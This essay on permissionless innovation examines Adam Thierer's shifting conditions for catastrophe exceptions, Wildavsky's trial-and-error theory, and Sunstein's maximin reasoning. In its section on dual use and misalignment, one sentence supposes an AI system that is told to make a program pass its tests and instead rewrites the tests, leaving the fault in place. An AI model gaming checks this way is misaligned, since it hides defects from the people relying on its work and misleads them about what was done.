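# Catastrophic-risk exceptions in the case for permissionless innovation

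## Permissionless innovation and who argues for it

Permissionless innovation is the policy default that people may develop and sell new technologies without prior approval, and that society deals with harms as they appear. The opposing default, the precautionary principle, allows a government to restrict a technology until its developers show that it is safe enough. Much of the argument over drones, genetic tests, driverless cars and artificial intelligence (AI), especially in the United States, is about which default to choose. Yet most people who defend permissionless innovation still want governments to control a few things in advance, including weapons of mass destruction, nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. It is hard to explain why these things should be exceptions when others are not, and to decide whether the most capable AI systems should be exceptions too.

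### Who has to prove what

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the position at book length in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), which he wrote at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He did not invent the phrase, and in a later talk, posted on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he said he had been unable to find out who did. People sometimes credit Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and US Navy rear admiral, who remarked that it is easier to ask forgiveness than permission, but she seems never to have used the term.

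Thierer's "permission question" is whether the creators of a new technology must seek officials' approval before they develop and deploy it. He argues that they should not have to, and that experiments with new technologies and business models should be allowed by default. Anyone who wants to stop one must make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm to society. Believers in precaution, as he describes them, would require approval and hold an innovation back until its developers can prove that it will not harm any person or group or upset any existing law, norm or tradition.

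This burden of proof matters most when nobody yet knows whether a product is harmful, as is usual with new technology. In one of Thierer's examples, the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that regulates medicines, ordered 23andMe to stop marketing a $99 home genetic test. Suppose there is no good evidence on whether customers will misread their results and come to harm. A regulator who follows the precautionary principle keeps the test off the market, and one who follows Thierer leaves it on sale, even though both have the same evidence.

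Thierer describes precaution as an opponent of it, and many of its supporters ask for less than he suggests. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' 1992 conference on environment and development, has a much milder version. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Thierer conceded in his Technology Liberation Front talk that the principle has many versions, which he compared to flavours of ice cream. He also conceded that his own side is vague. Few defenders of permissionless innovation want to abolish any law or agency, he said, and most use the term as shorthand for not rushing to regulate. The two camps also haven't agreed on what counts as a technological harm, which is a large gap because his default of permitting innovation depends on the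 meaning of "serious harm".

### Four responses to a risk

Between banning a thing and leaving it alone there are intermediate steps, and Thierer arranges the options along a line that he calls the risk response continuum:

1. Prohibition. The government bans a product, suppresses information or censors it outright.
2. Anticipatory regulation. The government lets the technology exist but sets conditions beforehand, such as licences, permits, administrative mandates or restrictive default settings.
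3. Resiliency. Schools, firms and agencies help people to handle the risk, through education, labelling, transparency and tools that users control.
4. Adaptation. People live with the risk and learn by experience, and social norms grow up around it.

Prohibition and anticipatory regulation are top-down responses that belong to the precautionary outlook. Resiliency and adaptation are bottom-up, and Thierer wants society to try them first. His favourite example of adaptation is the camera. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained that instantaneous photographs had invaded private life, but within a fairly short time people had worked out an etiquette for cameras and come to depend on them. The boundary between anticipatory regulation and resiliency is less firm than the numbering suggests. Thierer's chart puts "industry guidance" under anticipatory regulation and "self-regulation"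 under resiliency, so an industry safety code could fall under either, presumably depending on who wrote it and how free firms are to ignore it.

Lawyers express much the same contrast in terms of timing. Ex ante rules, such as licences, bans and required tests, apply before a harm occurs. Ex post remedies, such as lawsuits, prosecutions and recalls, apply after it. Thierer thinks ex post remedies should generally prevail. Under tort law, which covers civil wrongs, a firm needs no permission to sell a risky product, but it must pay for the damage if a court finds it liable, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. He also relies on property law, contract law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's policy statement on unfairness limits its power over unfair practices to those that cause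 substantial injuries, and excludes merely speculative ones. If legislators pass new rules for technology, Thierer would have each rule expire after eighteen months to two years unless they renew it.

His best example of how asking permission first can hurt a company is Free World Dialup, an American start-up that offered free voice calls over the internet. Its lawyers advised it to seek a ruling from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, which took eighteen months to decide that telecoms regulation did not apply. Skype's foreign founders had not waited, and by then they had a two-year lead. Free World Dialup later shut down. The account comes from Jonathan Askin, who was the company's legal counsel, and start-ups fail for many reasons, but it shows how a delay that looks harmless to a regulator can put a small firm out of business.

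Thierer does not, however, oppose all prior control. In an interview that Jared Meyer conducted and published as *Entrepreneurs Should Be Innocent Until Proven Guilty*, Thierer gave a new drug's dangerous side effects as an example of the serious harm that would justify intervention.

### Why the case rests on error

The legal preference rests on a theory of how people become safer, and Thierer takes most of it from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Within days Wildavsky drafted a letter to the journal *American Scientist* defending his view that refusing all risk is the riskiest course. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) attacks the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes.

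He argues roughly as follows. People learn by finding out where they were wrong, so without error there is no learning. If people may act only when they know the outcome, they can do nothing new. Proving that no harm will ever occur is ruinously expensive, because the harms one can imagine are endless, while those that have actually happened are few. Doing nothing also has dangers, which people who demand guarantees overlook. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because somebody built the early ones and saw what went wrong. He remarked that the steam engine would never have passed a test that required proof of safety in advance.

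Wildavsky developed the idea in *Searching for Safety* (1988) by contrasting two strategies. Anticipation means preventing dangers before they occur, usually through central regulation. Resilience means coping with dangers as they appear and coming back stronger. The sociologist James Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, wrote that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people can predict what will change and know what to do about it. Otherwise he wanted more resilience, since a preventive measure may do more harm than good. In *Nuclear Power Regulation*, for example, Wildavsky and Nichols warned that one reactor safety system can interfere with another, so adding more systems often fails to make a plant safer.

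Virginia Postrel, an American writer, made a related case in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), though she wrote more about culture and politics than engineering. She divided people into those who want stability or central control and those she called dynamists, who accept an open-ended process of trial and competition. A dynamist treats mistakes as "correctable by-products of experimentation". She asks the public for forbearance, which includes not demanding an official ruling on every new development. Thierer quotes her throughout, and much of his argument, like hers, depends on mistakes being correctable.

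Short doubted the history Wildavsky relied on. Wildavsky observed that society grows safer even as new hazards keep arriving, and concluded that the new things must do more good than harm. Short replied that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that some of the improvement in health came from public monitoring that activist governments set up in advance. He also complained that Wildavsky considered total benefits and harms but paid little attention to how they were distributed. People who stand to suffer from somebody else's experiment may not think the lesson justifies the harm.

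### The errors nobody can correct

The theory works only for errors that people survive, notice and can put right. Wildavsky wrote that the stability of a whole system depends on risk-taking by its parts. Some firms fail, some designs break, and everyone else learns from them. If one mistake can destroy the whole system, or spread across it before anyone notices, no unharmed part is left to learn from it. Ex post remedies have the same limit, because a court can compensate victims only if there are survivors to sue and a defendant rich enough to pay. Thierer's rule that policy should follow evidence of concrete harm, not worst-case guesses, also gives little help, because the clearest evidence of an unprecedented disaster would be the disaster itself. A light-touch advocate, meaning anyone who argues for ex post remedies over ex ante rules in technology policy, may therefore still want a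 catastrophe exception: a class of technologies or harms for which that person accepts ex ante control.

The philosopher Robert Goodin raised this objection against nuclear power in 1980. He argued that trial and error is a good way to learn only where people have good reason to expect errors to be small and can recognise and correct them in time. He thought nuclear power met neither condition. Large accidents are physically possible, and radiation from a leaking waste store may injure people for years before anyone detects the effect.

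In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that the sensible question about nuclear power is how dangerous it is compared with the other sources of energy available at a price people will pay. He said he had no special fondness for reactors, but he would not impose a rule on them that he would refuse to impose on solar or wind power. He recommended that a country guard in advance against only the most likely or most dangerous evils, and keep several kinds of energy supply so that the failure of one does not cripple it. He would want to limit nuclear power if it looked set to dominate the industry.

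That is a good reply about electricity, but it already accepts prior control for the "most dangerous" cases. Variety also protects people only when failures stay separate, a condition that Short singled out as critical and that a contagious disease would break. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had come close to the same point a year before the accident. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, they granted that a society whose members believe the slightest error could bring catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. For them, this depended on how precarious people perceive their world to be. They left open how to tell whether the danger is real or imagined.

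The historical record is also inconclusive. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused close calls but no catastrophe in the United States, and whether this was luck or partly the result of deliberate protection. To the extent that deliberate protection prevented catastrophe, the record is evidence for some prior control as well as for learning by trial.

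### Dual use, misuse and misalignment

Whether anyone can correct an error depends partly on how it arises. A technology, material or finding is dual use if it serves both peaceful and harmful ends. For example, the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or, run for longer, for a bomb. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful end, as when a criminal has a chatbot write software that locks a hospital's files for ransom. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. A programmer might tell an AI system to make a program pass its tests, and find that it has rewritten the tests and left the fault in place. The ransom case has a culprit to prosecute, whereas nobody meant any harm in the programming case.

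### The advocates

People come to support permissionless innovation for different reasons. Free-market think tanks supply most of the formal arguments for it, and Thierer has worked at several. He has been at the Cato Institute, a libertarian organisation in Washington that starts from individual liberty and limited government, then at Mercatus, and later at the R Street Institute, also in Washington, which favours free markets and a small but effective government. The younger Abundance Institute focuses on clearing the way for emerging technologies, especially in AI and energy. Wildavsky's influence extends beyond these four organisations, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* repeats his lesson that people discover safety rather than design it. These advocates usually appeal to both freedom and prosperity. Thierer wrote in his book that permissionless innovation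 is, in a word, about freedom, while *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* (Thierer 2022) leads with economic growth.

Progress studies is a looser movement of writers and researchers who ask why living standards rise and what slows that rise. It took its name from a 2019 essay by Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at Mercatus. Its members tend to dislike slow permitting, but many also want governments to spend more on science and to spend the money better.

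Ecomodernists start from environmental concerns. They hold that dense cities, intensive farming and abundant clean energy let people prosper while leaving more of nature undisturbed. Their best-known research centre is the Breakthrough Institute in California. They object to precaution mainly when it blocks technologies they think the planet needs, especially nuclear power. Unlike Cato, they are comfortable with public investment.

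Technology investors have money at stake in what regulators allow, which is a reason to examine their arguments but doesn't refute them. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress.

Deregulatory officials have to apply such views in government. Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, argued in 2013 for "a dose of regulatory humility". She wanted officials to study an innovation, look for likely harms and check whether existing law already covers them before assuming they need new rules. The groups of advocates also overlap. David Sacks, for example, is a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

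Supporters of permissionless innovation mostly agree about taxi apps and home genetic tests. A technology that could kill on a large scale may divide them, because they oppose precaution for different reasons. Someone who relies on Wildavsky has grounds for an exception wherever a mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. A libertarian is more likely to ask whether the activity endangers people who never agreed to the risk. An ecomodernist may have campaigned for nuclear reactors for years without forming a settled view on AI. Officials must also consider foreign rivals, which can lead them to restrict exports of a product they regard as perfectly safe at home.

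## Thierer's test for when precaution is justified

Adam Thierer has been more explicit than most light-touch advocates about when he would accept a catastrophe exception. His test is a short list of adjectives that describe the harm, such as "immediate" and "irreversible". He has used it since 2016 in two books, in blog posts and in an interview. The adjectives and the word joining them vary, and depending on the version, the test covers almost any harm or almost none.

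### How the wording changed

In the first edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer offered little beyond his demand for a "compelling case" of serious harm. He came closer to a test in describing existing American law, which he said has sometimes set aside its usual presumption in favour of experiment when a potential harm is "extreme in character" and directly threatens people's physical well-being. He called these cases extremely rare and said they mostly involved health and safety measures, but he didn't say how a regulator should recognise new ones.

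In the preface to the 2016 edition, Thierer reports that the main question people asked about the first edition was when it makes sense to regulate a technology in advance, and he added a section to answer it. He gives uranium and bazookas as two obvious examples of things governments restrict. Beyond those, he would accept "at least a light version" of the precautionary principle where an innovation threatens "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" harm. He proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for such cases, a name the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already used for a principle of his own.

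A table in the same section adds "highly probable" at the top, making five conditions. Thierer contrasts these with the kinds of harm that generally don't justify precaution: highly improbable, intangible or "psychic", distant or on an unclear timeline, reversible, and mundane or trivial. Three pages later, he describes the outcomes that should concern policymakers as "immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic", which leaves out tangibility and probability and joins the other three conditions with "or".

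He has kept changing the list since. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, a book about innovators who work around the law, Thierer (2020) joins the conditions with "or" and adds a sixth, a direct threat to "life and limb". A February 2022 post on Technology Liberation Front lists four conditions joined with "and". By May he had returned to six conditions joined with "or", in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft for a study of AI policy. He gave the strictest version in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, where he joined all five conditions from the 2016 table with "and".

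| Where | Conditions on the harm | Linking word | What they would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer, 2016 edition, main text | tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | none | at least a light version of the precautionary principle |
| Thierer, 2016 edition, table | the same four, plus highly probable | none (five rows) | precaution "might make sense" |
| Thierer, 2016 edition, end of the section | immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | or | concern among policymakers |
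| Thierer, 2020 book | all five, plus directly threatening to life and limb | or | slowing or stopping a technology |
| Technology Liberation Front, February 2022 | tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic | and | at least a light version of the precautionary principle |
| Technology Liberation Front, May 2022 | all five, plus directly threatening to life and limb | or | the most extreme precautionary controls |
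| R Street Institute, interview | all five | and | some variant of the precautionary principle |

Probability was already in the 2016 table, and since then Thierer has dropped it, restored it and changed the linking word more than once, so the dates don't show a gradual tightening that ends with the interview. He has probably been recalling the features of a really bad risk, without meaning to write a rule that somebody might apply word by word.

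In the 2016 text and the February 2022 post, a harm must meet the conditions before the government may take even light precautions. In the May 2022 draft, the conditions apply only to the most extreme controls, so a government could still respond to a lesser risk with a milder measure, such as requiring accident reports. All the versions cover only government mandates. Thierer thinks precaution can be much wiser when families, firms and other organisations choose it.

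### "Or" and "and"

If each of the five conditions in the 2016 table is either met or not, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible kinds of harm. If the conditions are joined with "or", 31 of the 32 qualify, all except a harm that is improbable, intangible, distant, reversible and trivial. If they are joined with "and", only one qualifies. Dropping "highly probable" from the "and" version admits one more, an unlikely harm that meets the other four conditions. Many people who ask for an exception have this kind of unlikely but irreversible catastrophe in mind.

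Read literally, Thierer's test gives implausible results whether its criteria are joined by "or" or by "and". With "or", a new shoe that gives most buyers blisters would qualify, because blisters are highly probable, tangible and immediate. Thierer plainly doesn't want that, as he says the vast majority of cases fail his test. With "and", his own examples seem to fail. A private owner of raw uranium poses no immediate threat of catastrophe, and probably no likely one, since someone would first have to enrich it and build a weapon. A bazooka can kill at once, but only a roomful of people, and most owners might never fire one.

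Thierer relies on the "or" in his test in at least one case. In the May 2022 draft, he says that police use of certain profiling algorithms may already satisfy the test, and that autonomous weapons do. Profiling can ruin the life of someone the police wrongly suspect, but it is not a catastrophe on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and it is hard to see how it could qualify if every condition had to hold.

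More charitably, the conditions can be read as factors to weigh, so that the case for control grows stronger as a harm meets more of them, and meets them more clearly. This reading fits the phrase "might make sense" and Thierer's next step, telling policymakers to decide by benefit-cost analysis. It also makes the test much less definite, since two officials could agree on every factor and still disagree about the answer. Only the version with "and" gives a clear answer, so the next question is what each condition does when a harm has to meet all of them.

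### What each condition requires

Tangible harm, in Thierer's table, means physical harm. Accident records, laboratory tests or an engineer's model of how a machine fails could establish it. The condition excludes many of the complaints he answers in the book, such as that a wearable camera is creepy. It is a poor fit for digital harm. Suppose attackers wipe a bank's records and thousands of people lose their savings. Nobody is hurt physically, but the loss isn't "psychic" either. In 2014 he mocked talk of "cyber bombs", arguing that nobody can bomb anyone with binary code. He granted in the same book that privacy violations involving medical or financial information can directly threaten a person's well-being or property, so he would presumably count the lost savings as a harm, but the table has no place for them. It also has no place for human cloning and genetic experimentation, for which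 he argues for prudence separately because they raise the question of what it means to be human.

"Immediate" could mean that a harm will begin soon, or that it will spread quickly once it begins. Thierer contrasts it with harms that are "distant" or on an unclear timeline, so he seems to mean that it will begin soon. To meet the condition, a critic would need to show a known mechanism and a near date. One reason for the condition is that people have time to study a harm that is decades away and adapt to it. But slow harms often give no warning. Asbestos causes cancer decades after a worker inhales the fibres, so by the time doctors had linked the two, many people who still felt well had already inhaled enough to kill them. That harm was physical, irreversible and very large, but it was also distant when a ban would have done the most good. The relevant date for a slow harm is therefore the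 last one on which anyone can still prevent it.

Irreversibility is the condition closest to the theory of trial and error that Thierer takes from Wildavsky. A critic could meet it by showing that no recall, treatment or clean-up would undo the damage, as with an organism that spreads on its own after escaping. Products that a company can withdraw or redesign fall outside it. But every death is irreversible, so ladders would meet the condition if it applied to each victim. The condition is more useful if it depends on whether people can still stop using a technology after they find out what it does.

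Thierer gives no number for "catastrophic". In 2014 he wrote of catastrophic harm to "individual or environmental well-being", which suggests that a harm to one person could be enough. He contrasts "catastrophic" with "mundane", which leaves a wide gap between the two. His 2014 book notes that more than thirty thousand people die in car collisions in the United States each year. Those deaths are highly probable, physical, immediate and irreversible, so if thirty thousand deaths a year count as catastrophic, cars meet the strictest version of his test for precaution. He doesn't want that result. *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, an article by a Mercatus colleague in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes him as saying that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and automobiles from the start. So "catastrophic" has to mean something like a great loss in a single event, or one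 that threatens a whole society. Without such a limit, his test can be too broad as well as too narrow.

"Highly probable" can't be applied without a unit, such as one person or a whole country. Suppose a million people own bazookas and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of firing at a crowd in a given year. Harm from any one owner is very unlikely, yet the country should expect about ten attacks a year. Thierer's May 2022 draft suggests that he would count by country, because he justifies control by what "unrestricted use" would bring. His test would then justify controlling bazookas. But counting by country doesn't help with an event that has never happened, because it has no observed frequency. Thirty years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000 a year, thirty years without one would still be 97% likely, and it would take about 3,000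 such years to rule out that chance with the usual 95% confidence. A critic therefore can't show from the record that the disaster is probable, and a developer can't show that it isn't. Since Thierer leaves the burden of proof with the critic, his test doesn't justify precaution against unprecedented disasters.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths

Take an invented technology that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills ten million people. To keep the comparison simple, assume that everyone agrees on these figures. The expected number of deaths per year is

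$$0.001 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000.$$

Over fifty years, the chance of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%. That is not highly probable on any ordinary meaning of the words. The accident only becomes more likely than not after about 693 years. In the version with "and", the technology fails the test, and the government may not impose even light precautions.

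A hypothetical kitchen gadget gives 100,000 people a mild burn every year, and each burn heals within a week. This harm is almost certain, tangible and immediate, but it is neither irreversible nor catastrophic. The gadget therefore also fails the test if every condition is required, while both products qualify if any one condition is enough. Counting conditions doesn't separate them either, because each product meets three. The dangerous technology's harm is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but it doesn't count as probable or immediate because nobody can say in which year the accident would come.

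Benefit-cost analysis distinguishes the two technologies. Suppose a regulator values each life saved at $10 million, the order of magnitude US agencies use, and each burn avoided at $500. Removing the risk from the dangerous technology is then worth up to $100 billion a year, while removing the burns is worth $50 million. Thierer recommends both the conditions and the analysis, but here they conflict. If a technology must meet the conditions before it is analyzed, the analysis that would have justified control never takes place.

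Thierer could fairly reply that the example leaves out the technology's benefits. If it also saved 15,000 lives a year, a complete ban would be expected to cause 5,000 more deaths a year than it prevented, and he would be right to oppose it. But a containment rule that cut the yearly chance of an accident to 1 in 10,000 and gave up a tenth of the benefit would prevent 9,000 expected deaths a year, while 1,500 fewer lives would be saved. Such a rule is moderate ex ante control, the "light version" of precaution that he says he can accept, yet his probability condition rules it out.

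The condition also fits poorly with the theory of trial and error. The gadget hurts people every week, so its maker quickly learns about the fault. The dangerous technology may run for decades without an accident anyone could learn from, and then kill ten million people. Requiring high probability therefore limits precaution to harms that appear early, where trial and error works best.

### Why he keeps the conditions strict

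The best argument for strict conditions is the record of people who imagined disasters and demanded bans. Thierer calls this threat inflation, which he defines, following the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, as an attempt by elites to create concern beyond what "a disinterested analysis would justify". He had heard warnings of a "digital Pearl Harbor" and a "cyber 9/11" in debates over online security, and he thought such worries were almost always overblown.

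Thierer's most detailed case is the alarm over MySpace, an early social network. In 2005 and 2006, several state attorneys general and lawmakers claimed that such sites were a playground for sexual predators. The US House of Representatives voted for a bill to ban social networks in schools and libraries, with 410 votes in favor, but it died in the Senate. Thierer says that there was almost no basis for the panic. He cites the journalist Daniel Gardner, who traced how people had circulated estimates of 50,000 to 75,000 kidnapped children a year, when only about 115 a year were kidnapped in the way parents feared, by a stranger or slight acquaintance. The murder of a child is physical, irreversible and not mundane, so most of Thierer's conditions would not have ruled out the bill, but his probability condition would have.

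Thierer also borrows from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argued that legislators overreact to their fear of the "Superuser", a computer user with almost magical powers, by passing broad, vague laws that catch innocent people. Thierer quotes a related point from Wildavsky, that anyone can turn ordinary conditions into a disaster by lining up enough unlikely events. A scenario with five steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance of following from the one before, has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of coming true.

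The ban itself also has costs, which politicians tend to overlook because nobody sees the medicine that a company never developed. Thierer wants every proposed rule to go through a strict benefit-cost analysis that includes the option of not regulating, and he complained in 2014 that the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission were not required to do one. He adds, quoting Sunstein, that "it makes no sense to take steps to avert catastrophe" if those steps create catastrophic risks of their own. In the May 2022 draft, he also argues that precautionary rules can cover problems that never arise and miss the ones that do, because only experience reveals some faults.

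The writer in Reason says that regulators will act even on a "low-probability worst-case scenario", and that companies already in the market usually benefit. Her example is a gout remedy that people had used for hundreds of years. After one small company tested it, the Food and Drug Administration rewarded the company with a licence that kept most competitors out, and the price rose from 25 cents a pill to $5. She paraphrases Thierer's test as "irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic" and applies it to drones. She thinks drone flights directly above airport runways might deserve some control, but most other commercial flights don't carry that risk, and the near-total federal ban of the time covered them as well. The conditions work well here because they confine the rule to where the danger is.

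All of this supports requiring evidence much more than it supports requiring high probability, and "highly probable" combines the two. An engineer can have excellent evidence that a dam will fail about once in a thousand years, even though such a failure is unlikely. The MySpace bill would also have failed a test that required only evidence, because its supporters had the numbers badly wrong.

Using expected value also would not let people dictate policy with a frightening story, at least if one counts only people now alive. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all eight billion of them comes to eight expected deaths a year, which would not justify much of a ban. But for a new technology, nobody may know whether the chance is one in a billion or one in 100,000, which would mean 80,000 expected deaths a year. Supporters of a ban and sellers of the product can then each pick the figure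 that suits them. Thierer's condition prevents this dispute by ruling out both figures, but it also rules out the 1-in-1,000 case, where people do know the chance. He could keep that case by requiring critics to justify their estimate and then letting the benefit-cost analysis decide. In his May 2022 draft, he comes close to this by saying that critics need to prove a risk with techniques that weigh both costs and benefits.

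### Hard law for existential threats

Much of Thierer's work since the first book is about soft law, meaning informal, collaborative arrangements, such as codes of conduct, that officials cannot enforce as they enforce statutes. He thinks soft law can fill many of the gaps that legislation leaves in a fast-moving field. But in a 2020 Technology Liberation Front post summarising chapter 7 of *Evasive Entrepreneurs*, he says that in some cases it "simply will not cut it". He writes that there may be genuine existential threats that deserve more attention because "the scope, severity, and probability of severe risk are present". Those threats will still need hard law, even though it faces many of the difficulties that have led agencies to use soft law elsewhere.

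This test is broader than the strict list. It drops immediacy, so slow and distant dangers can qualify, and it drops any separate requirement of irreversibility, though extinction would meet that anyway. Thierer still requires probability, but he asks only that it be "present" and doesn't say it must be high. The ten-million-death technology would be much more likely to qualify under this wording, at least on severity.

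Thierer also narrows the class of risks that justify precaution by defining "existential" strictly. An existential risk must bear directly on humanity's ability to survive, and he complains that pundits attach the word to almost every new technology. He accepts that heavy use of social media may threaten privacy and data security, but not that it threatens existence as the spread of chemical or nuclear weapons does. Chemical weapons are a doubtful example, since it is hard to see how they could end humanity, and he seems to be using "existential" here to mean something closer to "catastrophic". He asks for risks to be ranked because society has limited resources and because, he argues, if everything is existential then nothing is.

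In his 2020 post, Thierer gives no threshold for scope, severity or probability, and he doesn't explain how the three relate to the longer list he was using in the same book. He asks what kind of international regime could deal with rogue actors and what people can learn from past efforts to enforce controls on chemical and nuclear weapons, but says he is only scratching the surface. He returned to some of these questions in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer 2023), a study of autonomous weapons and superintelligence.

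## Other grounds for making an exception

Thierer's conditions all describe the harm. An advocate could also base a catastrophe exception on weapons purpose, controllability (whether anyone can keep track of the technology), national security (whether an enemy could use it) or public funding. With severity, that makes five possible grounds. Four of the five support guarding plutonium, so a person who wants it guarded might hold any of the four. The grounds lead to different conclusions about reactors, viruses, AI models and chips.

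### Severity

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has developed this ground most fully. He does not advocate light-touch regulation, but he shares the objection to precaution as a general rule. In the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, he argued that a government that tried to take precautions against everything would be paralysed, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. He still thought it sensible to pay to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism.

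Sunstein (2006) later proposed, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, that governments should guard against the worst case wherever a catastrophe could happen. He gave three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and whose benefits come in the distant future. And some dangers involve what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, as distinct from risk, meaning that people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. A critic can't show that such a danger meets Thierer's "highly probable" condition.

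Maximin is one rule for choosing under Knightian uncertainty. It means taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two choices. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose the second. But if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, and that the second choice nearly always ended in the slap, you might prefer the first.

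Sunstein doesn't recommend maximin in general, because he expects it to make people worse off. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, names four conditions under which it becomes attractive:

1. The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that its expected cost may still justify eliminating it.
3. Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.
4. The probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

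Conditions 1 and 2 are ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The hypothetical technology with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing ten million people meets condition 2, although Thierer's strict list excludes it. Conditions 3 and 4 are harder to apply when removing the danger would be very expensive or would also remove large gains. Sunstein also warns about "miracles", the opposite of worst cases, where a technology has a low or unknown chance of an extraordinarily large benefit.

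In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from artificial intelligence within fifty years is 10% or 60%. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin (choosing the option with the least bad worst case) plausible where there are no reliable probabilities, where the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept, and where the chooser cares little about gains above the safe minimum. Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle and added that the threat must be credible. Sunstein replies that in real disputes people almost never care so little about the gains. Eliminating the worst cases of AI, he writes, would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

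He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, and nobody knows the odds. Maximin would require banning it, but a regulator who can easily absorb a $10 million loss might well allow it. Sometimes officials can decide from a range alone. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. This method fails when a technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to enormous, and the costs could include extinction.

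His two questions and Gardiner's demand for a credible threat together give a usable rule for exceptions based on severity. Under this rule, a technology should be controlled in advance if its worst credible outcome is far worse than anything that could result from controlling it, and if controlling it sacrifices relatively little. A safety test will usually meet the second condition more easily than a ban, because people keep most of the technology's benefits.

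Genetically modified crops are an awkward counterexample to the severity ground. In 2006 Gardiner thought them a good case for his principle, but Sunstein now says the example looks badly out of date. Strict rules against the crops might have deprived very poor people of a cheap source of nutrition. A defender of the severity ground can answer that the feared disaster was never credible. But Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already assigned it some kind of probability, and the severity ground was supposed to guide regulators who have no probabilities to use.

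Sometimes a long record gives a rough probability. The philosophers Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, consider the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact, will wipe out humanity. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance had been 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been

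$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{2000} \approx 0.018,$$

so the true risk is probably lower. Nobody has a record of that length for nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. The little evidence there is looks worse, since President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the philosopher Max More puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions, and considers a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". More co-founded the Extropy Institute, which promoted technology as a way to extend human life and abilities. He gives proven threats priority over hypothetical ones, and thinks officials should discount a harm if people could adapt to it. His first objection to the precautionary principle, that it always assumes the worst case, would also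 apply to maximin. Like Thierer, More counts lost progress as a harm, and a writer on the economics site Econlib (2007) praised him for this.

More's wording is still looser than Thierer's strictest list. He requires a "significant" probability of harm, which is a lower threshold than "highly probable", and he uses immediacy and irreversibility only to set priorities among remedies, so a slow or distant harm could still justify a restriction. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of ten million deaths might be enough. He and Sunstein disagree about cases where the probability is unknown. Supporters of a restriction then can't show that the probability is significant, so More's rule leaves the technology unrestricted, while Sunstein would go on to ask how burdensome the precaution would be.

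### Weapons purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a good model for a rule based on purpose. Its member states promise never to develop or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. An advocate of light-touch regulation could generalise this into a rule that controls in advance anything whose only serious use is to kill or destroy, and leaves dual-use things free.

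The rule is appealing because it gives up little. Nobody loses a peaceful product when a government bans nerve gas shells, so Rawls's condition about not caring for the gains does hold here. The rule also keeps regulators away from kitchen knives, fertiliser and general-purpose software, whose makers can't prevent every misuse. Thierer's bazooka fits the rule fairly well, but his other example, uranium, doesn't, because most uranium goes into power stations.

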